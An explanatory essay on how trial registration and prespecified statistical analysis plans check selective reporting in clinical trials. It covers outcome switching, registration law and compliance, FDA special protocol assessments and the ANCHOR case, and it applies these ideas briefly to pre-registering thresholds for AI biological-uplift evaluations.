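# Trial Registration and Prespecified Analysis Plans as Checks on Selective Reporting

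## What selective reporting is and how a dated plan exposes it

In a clinical trial, investigators give one group of patients a treatment, give another group a placebo or a different treatment, and compare how the two groups fare. In a randomised trial, chance decides which group each patient joins, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Randomisation protects the comparison, but the investigators still write the report after they know the results.

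Selective reporting means choosing which outcomes, analyses or studies to report after seeing how they came out. Medicine has two main safeguards against it. Registration is a dated entry in a public registry, made at or before the start of a trial, that states the trial's design and the outcomes it will measure. A prespecified analysis plan sets out how the investigators will analyse the data, and is fixed before they learn which treatment did better. Researchers outside medicine use a similar safeguard called preregistration, in which they lodge a dated study plan before they see the data.

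The same worry now arises in a much newer field, where companies that build AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon and largely judge the results themselves. Most of the experience with dated plans comes from drug trials, so we start with one.

### An invented trial

Suppose a company tests a pill for arthritic knees by giving it to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Its plan names a primary outcome, which is the one measure chosen in advance for judging the trial. Here, that is the average fall in pain after 12 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 10, among everyone who entered the trial. The plan also names nine secondary outcomes, including stiffness, walking speed and sleep.

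Pain falls by 2.1 points on the pill and by 1.8 on placebo. The p-value is 0.36, which means that if the pill did nothing, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in 36 trials out of 100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the pill has failed to reach that threshold.

The quickest rescue is outcome switching: dropping, adding, promoting or demoting outcomes relative to the prespecified ones without saying so. Sleep happened to improve, with a p-value of 0.03, so the paper presents sleep as the primary outcome and pain moves to a table near the back. (Some writers use the term more broadly. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, also count altered definitions and altered assessment times.)

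The company could instead keep pain as the main outcome and change the analysis. Nine patients on the pill skipped more than half their doses and did badly. Without them, the remaining 91 improve by an average of 2.3 points, against 1.8 on placebo, and the p-value drops to 0.13. Nobody checks for placebo patients who skipped doses. Next, the analyst stops comparing averages and counts the patients whose pain fell by at least 2 points. That gives 55 of 91 on the pill and 47 of 100 on placebo, with a p-value of 0.06. The clinic also recorded pain at week 8, when the counts were 57 of 91 and 46 of 100, and using those brings the p-value to 0.02. The paper reports accurate numbers and concludes that the pill relieves pain.

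Each of those steps has a reasonable defence. A drug can't help people who don't take it, and patients care more about noticeable relief than about averages. The same choices would have been fine if made beforehand, and a reader who has only the paper can't tell whether they were.

Real data can be just as pliable. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, went back to a trial called TRIGGER, which compared two policies for giving blood transfusions to patients with bleeding in the upper gut. The main clinical outcome was "further bleeding". They varied three parts of its definition:

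- whether to count bleeding that had never stopped, or only bleeding that restarted
- whether to accept a clinician's judgement, or insist on seeing the bleed directly
- whether to stop counting when the patient left hospital, or at day 28

The re-analysis therefore used eight definitions of further bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 (1 would mean no difference between the policies), and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Five of the eight results were significant. Two definitions differed only in their time limit, and the p-value was 0.18 for bleeding in hospital and 0.002 for bleeding by day 28. The re-analysis covered a single feasibility trial and is not evidence that the TRIGGER investigators misreported anything. But a plan that specified only "further bleeding" would allow any of the eight definitions. Kahan and Jairath suggest that investigators could publish in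 advance the computer code that will turn the raw data into the outcome.

### How fast chance adds up

Go back to the knee pill and assume that it does nothing at all. Assume too that its ten outcomes are independent, so that the result on one carries no information about the others. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves

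1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

as the chance of at least one "significant" result from a useless pill. With 20 outcomes it is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%.

Those figures count false results in both directions, but a company looking for good news can use only the half that favour its pill. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counts only that half. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring the drug, so with ten independent outcomes the chance that at least one does is about 22%. Real outcomes also overlap, since people in less pain tend to sleep better, and the FDA notes that correlated outcomes may inflate the error by less. The percentages therefore illustrate how testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false result, but they don't estimate the error rate of any actual trial.

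Statisticians can correct for multiple testing. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten outcomes each one needs a p-value below 0.005. This requires knowing how many tests were run. Readers can't tell from a published paper how many analyses its authors tried and left out, so they need a document written before the results were known.

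### Registry entry, protocol and statistical analysis plan

There are three such documents, and people often run them together.

| | What it fixes | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Treatments, who may take part, planned sample size, primary and key secondary outcomes | Before the first participant joins | Anyone |
| Protocol | How the investigators will run the whole trial, with the main features of the analysis | Before the first participant joins; later versions carry their own dates | The ethics committee; the public if the investigators publish or post it |
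| Statistical analysis plan (SAP) | The analysis in full: exclusions, tests, handling of missing data | Before unblinding, the moment when analysts learn which participants were in which group | The trial team; the public if the investigators publish or post it |

A trial's registry entry is short. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what protocols should contain, reproduces one for a New Zealand trial that compared capsules of gut bacteria with an antibiotic in patients with a stubborn bowel infection. The entry lists a sample size of 84, a primary outcome (sustained cure 12 weeks after treatment began), a registration date of 14 February 2024 and a planned first enrolment on 1 March. The World Health Organization's standard list of fields has none for the statistical test or for missing data.

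For the knee pill, a registry entry reading "average pain at 12 weeks" would expose the switch to sleep and the move to week 8. It might also expose the switch from averages to counting patients, if the company had included the word "average". It would not reveal the exclusion of the nine missing patients. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the sister guideline for reports of finished trials, warns that registry records often leave a lot of ambiguity about the analyses. A reader needs the protocol or the SAP to catch the exclusions.

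The SAP has a later deadline than the protocol, which could leave room for selective reporting. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the committee in charge of a trial should sign the protocol before any participant is assigned to a group, but it may sign the SAP at any point before the dataset closes for analysis. *Statistical Data Analysis*, a page of the UK's Clinical Trials Toolkit, sets the deadline at unblinding. By then the trial may have been collecting data for years. The argument for allowing this is that pooled data, without group labels, can show how many patients dropped out or how often the outcome occurred, but not which analysis would favour the drug. This argument holds less well for an open-label trial such as TRIGGER, where staff know throughout who is getting which treatment. The date on the SAP is then weaker evidence that it was written without knowledge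 of how the groups compared.

Protocols and statistical analysis plans (SAPs) are not always public, either. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, tells its researchers that US regulations require them to submit both documents to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. But in *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) found a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of 67 trials in leading journals.

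### Declared and undeclared changes

Investigators can amend any of these documents, but having a plan makes the changes visible and dated. Trials run for years, during which recruitment may stall or other studies may report results, and a plan that nobody could amend would sometimes force investigators to finish a trial they knew was badly designed.

One trial described in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* began with death from any cause as its primary outcome. Partway through, the data monitoring board saw from masked data that fewer patients were dying than predicted, so the trial could not reach its planned statistical power. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital with heart trouble. The trial's published report described the change, the reason for it and the circumstances.

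*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives another example, which is almost the same change as one in the invented trial. Amendment 5 to a protocol, dated 27 March 2022, replaced a secondary outcome, time on a ventilator after surgery, with the share of patients who spent more than seven days on one. The knee-pill analyst also replaced an amount with a count of patients past a cut-off. But here the document gives a reason (hospitals record the seven-day complication very reliably), and a reader can check the amendment's date against the date of unblinding.

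A change that investigators make because of unblinded results is post hoc, meaning that they decided on it after seeing the results. Declaring the change doesn't make it harmless or any less post hoc, but it does let readers discount it. On the ClinicalTrials.gov results form, shown in *Outcome Measure Template Example 1* (2017), whoever enters a result must label it primary, secondary, other prespecified or post hoc.

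Readers can't allow for a change that a report doesn't declare. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 reports had a primary outcome that differed from the registered one, and 16 of the 104 justified the difference. The other 88 differences may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down, and Prieto and colleagues are right that a discrepancy does not by itself establish bias. But without a stated reason, an outsider can't tell whether the change was justified.

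### Tests whose sponsor may hope to find nothing

An AI-bio evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause harm with biology. Some of these tests put questions to the model alone. Others resemble clinical trials. One group of volunteers works on a task with the model, another works with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the researchers compare their results. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as the score with AI divided by the score without, so 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so they do safer substitute tasks, and researchers don't yet know how well these predict people's ability to build one.

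Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. A decision rule states which test results would count as crossing a threshold. The public learns about a model's safety tests mainly from the developer's model report (also called a system card or model card), which may lack detail. Of nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate, four gave no sample size. Developers have some good reason to withhold details. A full protocol, or a detailed account of where volunteers got stuck and what helped them continue, could help attackers as well as researchers. But if a protocol is withheld, outsiders cannot compare it with the results.

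The incentive here can run backwards. A drug company wants its trial to show an effect, whereas an AI developer may prefer to find none, because a finding of danger brings costly safeguards or delay. Suppose that a model really does help people, and that the developer has five independent ways of analysing the data, each with 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists. All five will detect it with probability 0.8^5, about 33%. The chance that at least one misses it is

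1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

So a developer who can choose the decisive analysis afterwards has a two-in-three chance of finding a reassuring one. If it had to report all five, the chance that all five would be reassuring is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are also illustrative. Five analyses of the same volunteers overlap heavily and would tend to give the same result.

Some practices that keep drug companies honest, such as the Bonferroni correction, would make this worse. Correcting for five tests cuts the power of each from 80% to about 59%, which helps a developer who hopes to find no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, and they want studies to have at least 95% power and to report uncorrected p-values next to the corrected ones. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety, because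 a study that is too small will produce that result whatever the model can do. A developer who claims that a model is safe should have to show that the uplift is below a limit set before the results are in, because a limit chosen afterward can always be set just above them.

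## Registration rules and how far sponsors comply

Journals can push investigators to register their trials by refusing to publish those not registered in time, and governments can require registration by law.

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. The threat of rejection is serious for academics, who need publications, but it matters much less to a company whose drug has failed and that would be happy to leave the trial unpublished.

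Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors to register certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results there, whether or not a journal publishes them. (A sponsor is the company, university or other body that initiates a trial and has authority over it.) For years people disagreed about which trials the Act covered, and the Department of Health and Human Services tried to settle the question with a regulation known as the Final Rule. According to the registry's page *Final Rule (42 CFR Part 11) Information*, the rule took effect on 18 January 2017 and sponsors had until 18 April to comply.

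### Which trials US law covers

*Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), covers a trial if it assigns people to treatments, studies a drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates, and has a link to the United States. That link can be a single American site, a product made in the US and exported for the study, or an FDA file number for testing an experimental product.

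The law exempts Phase 1 drug trials, the small early studies that look mainly at safety and dosage, and small device feasibility studies. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a page from Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, says that trials of surgical techniques, stop-smoking programmes and talking therapies would probably fall outside the law too. For those trials, the journals' rule is often the main pressure to register.

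The Final Rule also requires sponsors to report results whether or not the FDA approves the product, for trials that finished collecting their primary data on or after 18 January 2017. For earlier trials, sponsors must report results only if the FDA has approved the product. A drug that failed those trials and never reached the market could therefore have no results on the registry, although one would expect failed drugs to have unflattering data.

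### Outcomes in advance, analyses afterwards

The US deadline for registration is looser than the journals'. Under the eCFR text, a sponsor has until 21 days after the first participant enrols. This makes little difference for the invented knee-pill trial, since the first patient's 12-week pain score would still be nine weeks away. But a trial of an anti-sickness drug for use after surgery might enrol 20 patients a day for ten days and follow each for 24 hours. Its sponsor could have all the data by day 11 and still register legally on day 20, though an ICMJE journal should reject the trial.

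For every primary and secondary outcome, the sponsor must enter three things:

- the name of the measure
- a description of the metric
- the time point at which investigators will assess it

Because the metric is compulsory, the knee-pill company would have to register an average change in pain, and readers could see if it later switched to counting patients. The required fields also cover the number of groups, how the investigators assign people to them, and who is masked. Like the World Health Organization's list, they leave out the details of the analysis.

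The sponsor must submit the protocol and the SAP as well, but only with the results. So US law publicly fixes a trial's outcomes in advance, or nearly in advance, but not its analyses. (The FDA itself often sees a company's protocol much earlier, and may agree the design with the company, but it does so privately.)

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is the day the investigators collect the last data for the primary outcome. Suppose the knee-pill company enrols its first patient on 1 March 2027 and records the last 12-week pain score on 1 June 2028. It must register the trial by 22 March 2027 and submit its results, protocol and SAP by 1 June 2029. If the pill is new and the company certifies that it is seeking approval or may do so later, it can postpone the results deadline by up to two years from the date of the certificate, possibly until mid-2031, when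 doctors may already have been reading the journal article for two years or more.

The sponsor dates the cover of each document, and the rule forbids false or misleading submissions. The cover date is still weaker evidence than a registry entry, because the registry holds the entry from the day the sponsor submits it. A reader who opens an SAP in 2031 with "April 2028" on its cover has to take the sponsor's word for the date.

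The results form can reveal some things that registration can't. If the number of people analysed differs from the number assigned to a group, the sponsor must briefly explain why, so the nine missing knee patients would have to be accounted for. The sponsor must also report any prespecified analysis that it carried out and any analysis that it has already made public. It could still skip a prespecified analysis, but a reader with the SAP could notice that it was missing.

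Sponsors may edit a registry entry while the trial runs and must update it at least once a year. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version public. A sponsor could change the registered outcome shortly before submitting a paper, and the current entry would then match the paper. Anyone checking for outcome switching therefore has to look at the entry's earlier versions.

### Room for secrecy

The US rule makes several allowances for confidentiality, which are relevant to AI because model developers also have reasons to keep test details private. Sponsors may redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the protocol and SAP. If a trial tests a device that the FDA has never approved or cleared, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the registry, withholds the registration until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier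 posting. If results are due before then, NIH posts the registration details with the results. Until the registration is posted, the public can't see which outcomes the sponsor specified, but NIH has a dated record of them.

A sponsor can also ask for a waiver from reporting results in extraordinary circumstances, on grounds of public health or national security. If the government grants one, the public record must note which elements it waived, so outsiders can see that information is missing and that the government approved the omission. The health secretary must also write to Congress within 30 days to explain the waiver.

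### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a sponsor needs authorisation before it can start a drug trial, and it applies through the same online system that feeds the public registry. Registration therefore comes before the trial starts, and regulators see the protocol before any participant receives the drug. The current regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires a summary of results within a year of the end of the trial. That year usually starts later than it does under the American rule, because sponsors may keep following patients long after measuring the primary outcome. The EU regulation also covers phase 1 trials.

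The UK's amended clinical trials regulations, which took effect on 28 April 2026, made registration of drug trials a legal duty. Research ethics committees had previously required it as a condition of approval. The regulations also require sponsors to publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end. Neither the EU nor the UK requires sponsors to publish a separate statistical analysis plan before a trial begins.

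### How many sponsors report on time

Most compliance figures measure only missing or late results, which can occur even when a sponsor registers its trial on time. A sponsor that registers late may also specify its outcomes after seeing the data, and one that meets every deadline may still publish a paper with a different primary outcome from the one it registered.

Missing and late results are the easiest to count, because a computer can search the registry for a results table and a date. To find an altered outcome, someone has to compare the registry entry with the paper, and US law doesn't require the two to agree. The Final Rule governs only what sponsors send to ClinicalTrials.gov, so a company that posted a disappointing pain result for its knee pill there and then published an article about sleep would have complied. A trial that registered two years late but posted its results promptly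 also counts as a success, so late registration can go unnoticed when the compliance figure is good.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) is the standard study of missing results. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry, over 316,000 trials, and identified 4,209 that were required to report results under the Final Rule by 16 September 2019. Of these, 1,722 (41%) had reported within the one-year deadline, 964 (23%) had reported late, and 1,523 (36%) had reported nothing. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. The share reporting on time stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first results under the rule were due.

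Industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with sponsors outside both industry and the US government, such as universities, after adjustment for other features of the trials. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31%. The gap by experience was even larger, with sponsors that had the most registered trials having 17 times the odds of reporting at all compared with the smallest sponsors.

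These figures are conservative because DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose legal status was unclear and 666 that had certificates allowing a delay. But they could also mislead, because a trial counts as unreported if its results appear only in a journal. The 36% is the share of trials that failed to post results where the law requires them, and some unknown portion of those trials had results that were public elsewhere.

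Two more recent estimates disagree. The FDA (2026) said in an April press release that 29.6% of studies that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026), by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, compares this with a figure of 21.5% from a widely used independent tracking tool.

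Compliance is hard to measure partly because nobody outside the government has an official list of the covered trials. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science notes that ClinicalTrials.gov holds this information but doesn't publish it, so the institute has to infer which trials are covered from other fields. The institute also assumes that every delay certificate lasts the full two years and waits an extra 30 days before calling a trial overdue, which lowers its count of overdue trials. The FDA has access to more information, but TranspariMED argues that the law is so badly written that officials must search each trial's files to be sure.

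Both 2026 estimates look better than the 2019 figure of 36%, but some improvement was likely even if sponsors had become no more punctual, because the share of trials that have ever reported tends to rise as trials age. In September 2019, no trial had been due under the Final Rule for more than about 20 months. By 2026, many had been due for years, so their sponsors had had longer to post results. The share reporting on time would be a better test of progress, but neither 2026 figure measures it.

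### Concealment or neglect

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it issued the press release, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise such companies, accept in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that this may happen in a limited number of cases, but say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business. The lawyers have an obvious interest in this more charitable explanation, but the 2019 data give it some support, since one would expect such lapses to be most common among small sponsors with little experience.

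In the same data, companies were more likely than other sponsors to report results by the deadline, but their trials that missed it were more likely to stay unreported than other sponsors' late trials. Companies may report routinely and hold back a few awkward trials, or the unreported trials may have belonged to abandoned products with no staff assigned to them.

The registry can't show whether sponsors forget to report results at random or forget the failures more often, because nobody can see the missing results. Random gaps would leave doctors with less evidence than they should have, but wouldn't bias it. If sponsors forget failures more often, even unintentionally, the published record will make treatments look better than they are.

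### Enforcement

The penalties are heavy on paper. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the steps. The FDA usually starts with a pre-notice letter warning the sponsor of a possible violation. If that fails, it can issue a formal, public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to submit the results. The sponsor may face a penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and up to $10,000 more for each day of delay after the 30 days. The daily figure has risen with inflation, and the Oxford tracker uses $11,569, the rate when its site launched. At that rate, a sponsor that still hadn't submitted results a year after the 30 days ended could in theory owe about $4.2 million. Government funders can also withhold grant money.

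The FDA had fined nobody as of May 2026, according to TranspariMED. It had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013, fewer than 20 a year, and had followed up with a formal notice only eight times, all since 2021. By comparison, 1,523 trials were missing results on a single day in 2019.

Most sponsors seem to comply after the FDA writes to them. The FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 42 pre-notices and two formal notices from its drug centre in 2025, and adds that nearly 90% of the recipients have since posted the required information. Some might have done so anyway, and the FDA chose whom to write to, so the figure doesn't show how much a letter would affect an average sponsor. Still, it is far above the share of sponsors who report on time unprompted, which suggests that many results are missing because nobody has asked for them.

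On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, linked to more than 3,000 trials, reminding them to submit results. The FDA said only that the trials "do not appear" to have submitted the required results, or may not have completed the registry's quality checks, and it asked for voluntary compliance. The agency later told *Undark* magazine, in a statement quoted by TranspariMED, that automated email let it reach more sponsors with the resources it had than case-by-case review would.

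Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expected the messages to prompt sponsors to report hundreds of missing results, and said that similar nudges from European regulators had worked well. His group had recommended the approach to the FDA, so he was not a neutral judge. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University who led a petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to start imposing fines.

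TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients through a Freedom of Information request and count how many of the missing results appear. Because the FDA contacted all the recipients on the same day, there will be no uncontacted group for comparison. The count will be most informative if compared with the rate at which overdue results were already arriving before March.

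## Analysis plans agreed with regulators before the results

US law does not require sponsors to publish their statistical analysis plan (SAP) until they post results. A drug regulator, however, can read a trial's plans years earlier and can agree to them in writing before the first patient joins. Such an agreement is the closest medicine comes to filing a threshold in advance.

### Drafting the plan

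*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), usually known as ICH E9, contains the main international rules. The ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The FDA's version leaves the technical detail of the analysis to the statistical analysis plan (SAP).

For years there was little guidance on what that detail should include. Gamble and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials*, surveyed British trial units, polled statisticians, editors and regulators, and settled on 55 items that a SAP should contain at minimum. Several would have hindered the knee-pill analyst in the invented trial. A SAP should define each outcome, with its units and any calculation behind it. It should state what counts as taking the treatment properly and which patients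 belong in each analysis. It should also list every revision, with the reason for it and whether it came before or after any early look at the results.

E9 says the main analysis should include every randomised patient, or as near to that as possible. Investigators may have grounds to leave out a patient who failed a major entry criterion, never took a dose or provided no data after joining. Skipping half the doses isn't one of those grounds, so the knee-pill company could not have dropped its nine patients from the main analysis. It could have added a second, "per protocol" analysis of patients who followed the instructions, but it would have had to define the exclusions before unblinding. Even then the result could be badly biased, because the patients who stop taking a pill are often the ones it isn't helping.

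The advice changes when a sponsor hopes to find no difference, for example between a cheap new pill and an established one. Dropouts and sloppy trial conduct tend to make the two groups look alike, so including every participant in the analysis no longer guards against a result biased in the sponsor's favor. Under E9, the sponsor should state in the protocol the largest difference that would be clinically acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) lies within that margin.

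Suppose the margin is 0.5 points of pain, and the new pill does 0.1 points worse, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points better to 0.7 points worse. The difference is not statistically significant, but the new pill fails because the data are compatible with its being 0.7 points worse, which is more than the margin allows. An AI developer who wants to claim that a model gives no dangerous help is in much the same position as the pill's sponsor.

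### Defining the effect exactly

A plan can specify the outcome, the patients and the test and still leave a large choice open, namely how to count patients who take other drugs during the trial. Suppose that some patients in the knee trial gave up waiting for relief and took strong painkillers, 10 of the 100 on the pill and 25 of the 100 on placebo. By week 12 these patients' pain had fallen by an average of 3 points in both groups. Among the rest, it had fallen by 2.0 on the pill and 1.4 on placebo. If everyone's recorded score is included, the average falls are 2.1 and 1.8, as before, a gap of 0.3.

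But the analyst could argue that treatment had failed anyone who needed a strong painkiller, and score those patients as unimproved. The averages become 1.8 and 1.05, and the gap grows to 0.75. If the scores are about as spread out as before, the p-value falls from 0.36 to roughly 0.02.

Both calculations are valid. The first measures the effect of prescribing the pill, whatever patients do afterwards, while the second measures improvement without the help of strong painkillers. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1), is meant to make investigators choose in advance which effect to measure. An exact statement of that effect is called an estimand. *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process*, from ECA, a training body for the drug industry, describes an estimand as specifying the population, the outcome and the handling of "intercurrent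 events". These are events after treatment starts, such as taking a strong painkiller, that prevent the outcome from being measured or change what the measurement means.

Investigators should also specify the main estimation method beforehand, along with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* adds that the final report should give the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group, and that anyone who changes the estimand should amend the protocol. Both requirements help outside readers. If the company adopted the second calculation after unblinding, for example, a reader with the protocol could see that it had answered a different question.

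### Blind review, sign-off and unblinding

After the last patient's last visit, the statisticians can see every pain score without knowing who took the pill. E9 recommends a blind review at this stage. The statisticians can decide how to treat an implausible value, which patients to exclude, or whether the scores are too skewed for the planned test. They can also add a variable that other recent research has found to matter. A decision that alters a main feature of the analysis requires a protocol amendment, while smaller changes go into the statistical analysis plan.

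Masked data can still reveal which treatment patients received. If the knee pill gave a third of its users a rash, an analyst might notice that patients with rashes were improving more and decide which patients to exclude on that basis. E9 calls for special care in such cases and bars anyone who has already seen unblinded results from the review.

The trial team then signs off the SAP and should formally record that date and the date it breaks the blind. Around the same time it locks the database, after which nobody should alter the data without a documented reason. The lock needs to come before unblinding, because someone who knew which group each patient was in could double-check only the disappointing scores. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), from the industry bodies ACRO and TransCelerate, lists a review of the database before unblinding among its safeguards. It also covers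 accidental and emergency unblinding, such as when a doctor has to find out what a sick patient has been taking. The team should document every such case and assess its effect on the results.

It is uncertain how much blinding statisticians achieves. Nottingham Clinical Trials Unit's *BOTS guidance* acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports current approaches, and argues against blinding the statistician in every trial. In an open-label trial with a subjective outcome, for instance, patients and doctors can bias the scores before a statistician sees them.

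After unblinding, the analysts should follow the plan, explain any departure from it, and keep planned and unplanned analyses strictly separate in the report. Under E9, only analyses planned in the protocol or its amendments can count as confirmatory.

Some trials also include an interim analysis, which compares the groups before the trial ends. The sponsor may then stop the trial early because the treatment clearly works, does harm, or has become unlikely to show a benefit (stopping for futility). The protocol should state the stopping rule. An independent committee often reviews the interim results, and the investigators should learn only whether to continue, stop or modify the trial.

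### Special Protocol Assessment

These records normally stay with the sponsor until it applies for approval. A company that wants the FDA's commitment earlier can ask for a special protocol assessment, a procedure Congress wrote into law in 1997. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes the process.

The company usually meets with the agency first, then submits a complete protocol for a single trial, along with specific questions about it. The submission should identify and justify the primary and secondary outcomes, explain how staff will measure them, and describe the statistical analysis, including how the company will limit false positives and handle missing data. If the company plans interim analyses, it gives the significance level for each. If it hopes to show that a drug is no worse than a rival by more than a set margin, it has to justify that margin.

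The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, but may take longer if it needs outside advice. The knee-pill company, due to enrol its first patient on 1 March 2027, would therefore have to submit by 15 January. A clinical trial that has begun screening or enrolling patients doesn't qualify. This deadline is much stricter than the usual one for an SAP, because the FDA judges the plan before any results exist.

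In its reply, the agency states whether it agrees. An agreement covers critical elements such as the entry criteria, dose, outcomes and planned analyses, but not every detail of the protocol. It also doesn't guarantee approval, which depends on the whole application. If the two sides can't agree, the company may still run the trial at its own risk.

Once the trial begins, the agreement mostly restrains the FDA. The agency can change it only with the company's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" crucial to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since the trial started. The FDA cannot force a company to keep its primary outcome, but if the company changes it without permission, the agency is no longer bound by the agreement. The knee-pill company could still submit its sleep results, but the reviewers would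 have the original plan.

The guidance gives an open-ended list of substantial scientific issues, such as new data that cast doubt on the agreed outcome, a safety concern, a change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, or false or missing information in the company's submission. BIO (2016), a biotechnology trade association, had asked for the draft guidance to describe the phrase more fully so that companies could judge the value of an agreement. Before rescinding an agreement, the FDA must give written reasons and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal afterwards. Much of this happens out of public view. For instance, when the FDA takes a submitted protocol to an advisory committee, the discussion is generally closed.

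The FDA says its drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. This low rate probably overstates how secure the agreements are, because the agency has no reason to rescind one if the drug fails its trial. Companies would learn more from how often the FDA honoured its agreements when the trial succeeded and the agency had come to doubt the agreed measure, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

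### ANCHOR: when the measure stops meaning what it did

The drug company Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified ingredient of fish oil. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, mainly to prevent inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people already taking statins whose triglycerides were high but below 500 mg/dL. NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) estimated that 20% of the US population would become eligible.

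The ANCHOR trial tested Vascepa in these patients under a special protocol agreement. Its primary outcome was the change in triglycerides. Doctors treat moderately raised triglycerides in the hope of preventing heart attacks and strokes, so the trial used triglycerides as a surrogate, or stand-in, for those outcomes. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), the FDA director whose office oversaw the review called the trial adequate and well controlled and confirmed that triglycerides fell significantly compared with placebo.

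Three other trials undermined the surrogate. All gave patients a second drug on top of a statin, and all reported whether they went on to have heart attacks, strokes and similar events:

- ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, tested fenofibrate.
- AIM-HIGH, published in December 2011, tested niacin in 3,414 patients and ended early for lack of benefit.
- HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin with a second ingredient in 25,673 patients and reported in March 2013, a month after Amarin had applied for the wider approval.

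In each trial the added drug lowered triglycerides, and in none did it significantly reduce cardiovascular events.

In October 2013 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether it should approve the wider use before Amarin finished REDUCE-IT, its trial of heart attacks and strokes. The committee voted 9 to 2 against. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reports that the agency then rescinded the agreement and that Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading. Amarin asked for reconsideration and appealed twice, without success, and the FDA declined to approve the wider use.

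Amarin had reason to object, because none of the three trials had tested Vascepa and two of them had reported before the company applied. In later guidance, the FDA promises to convey a decision to rescind as early as possible, but Amarin learned of this one after it had completed its own trial. Still, the FDA did not single Amarin out. Rosebraugh describes how the agency also removed the approved use alongside statins from the labels of two rival drugs, Niaspan and Trilipix, on the same evidence.

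Nobody accused Amarin of switching outcomes. The plan was sound when the FDA agreed to it, and the company followed it. But the FDA later lost confidence in the measure, and if it had kept to the agreement, it would have approved a drug for millions of people based on a test it no longer believed in. The FDA already knew ANCHOR's result when it changed its mind, which would normally be grounds for suspicion, but its reason came entirely from other trials and would have been just as good if ANCHOR had never reported.

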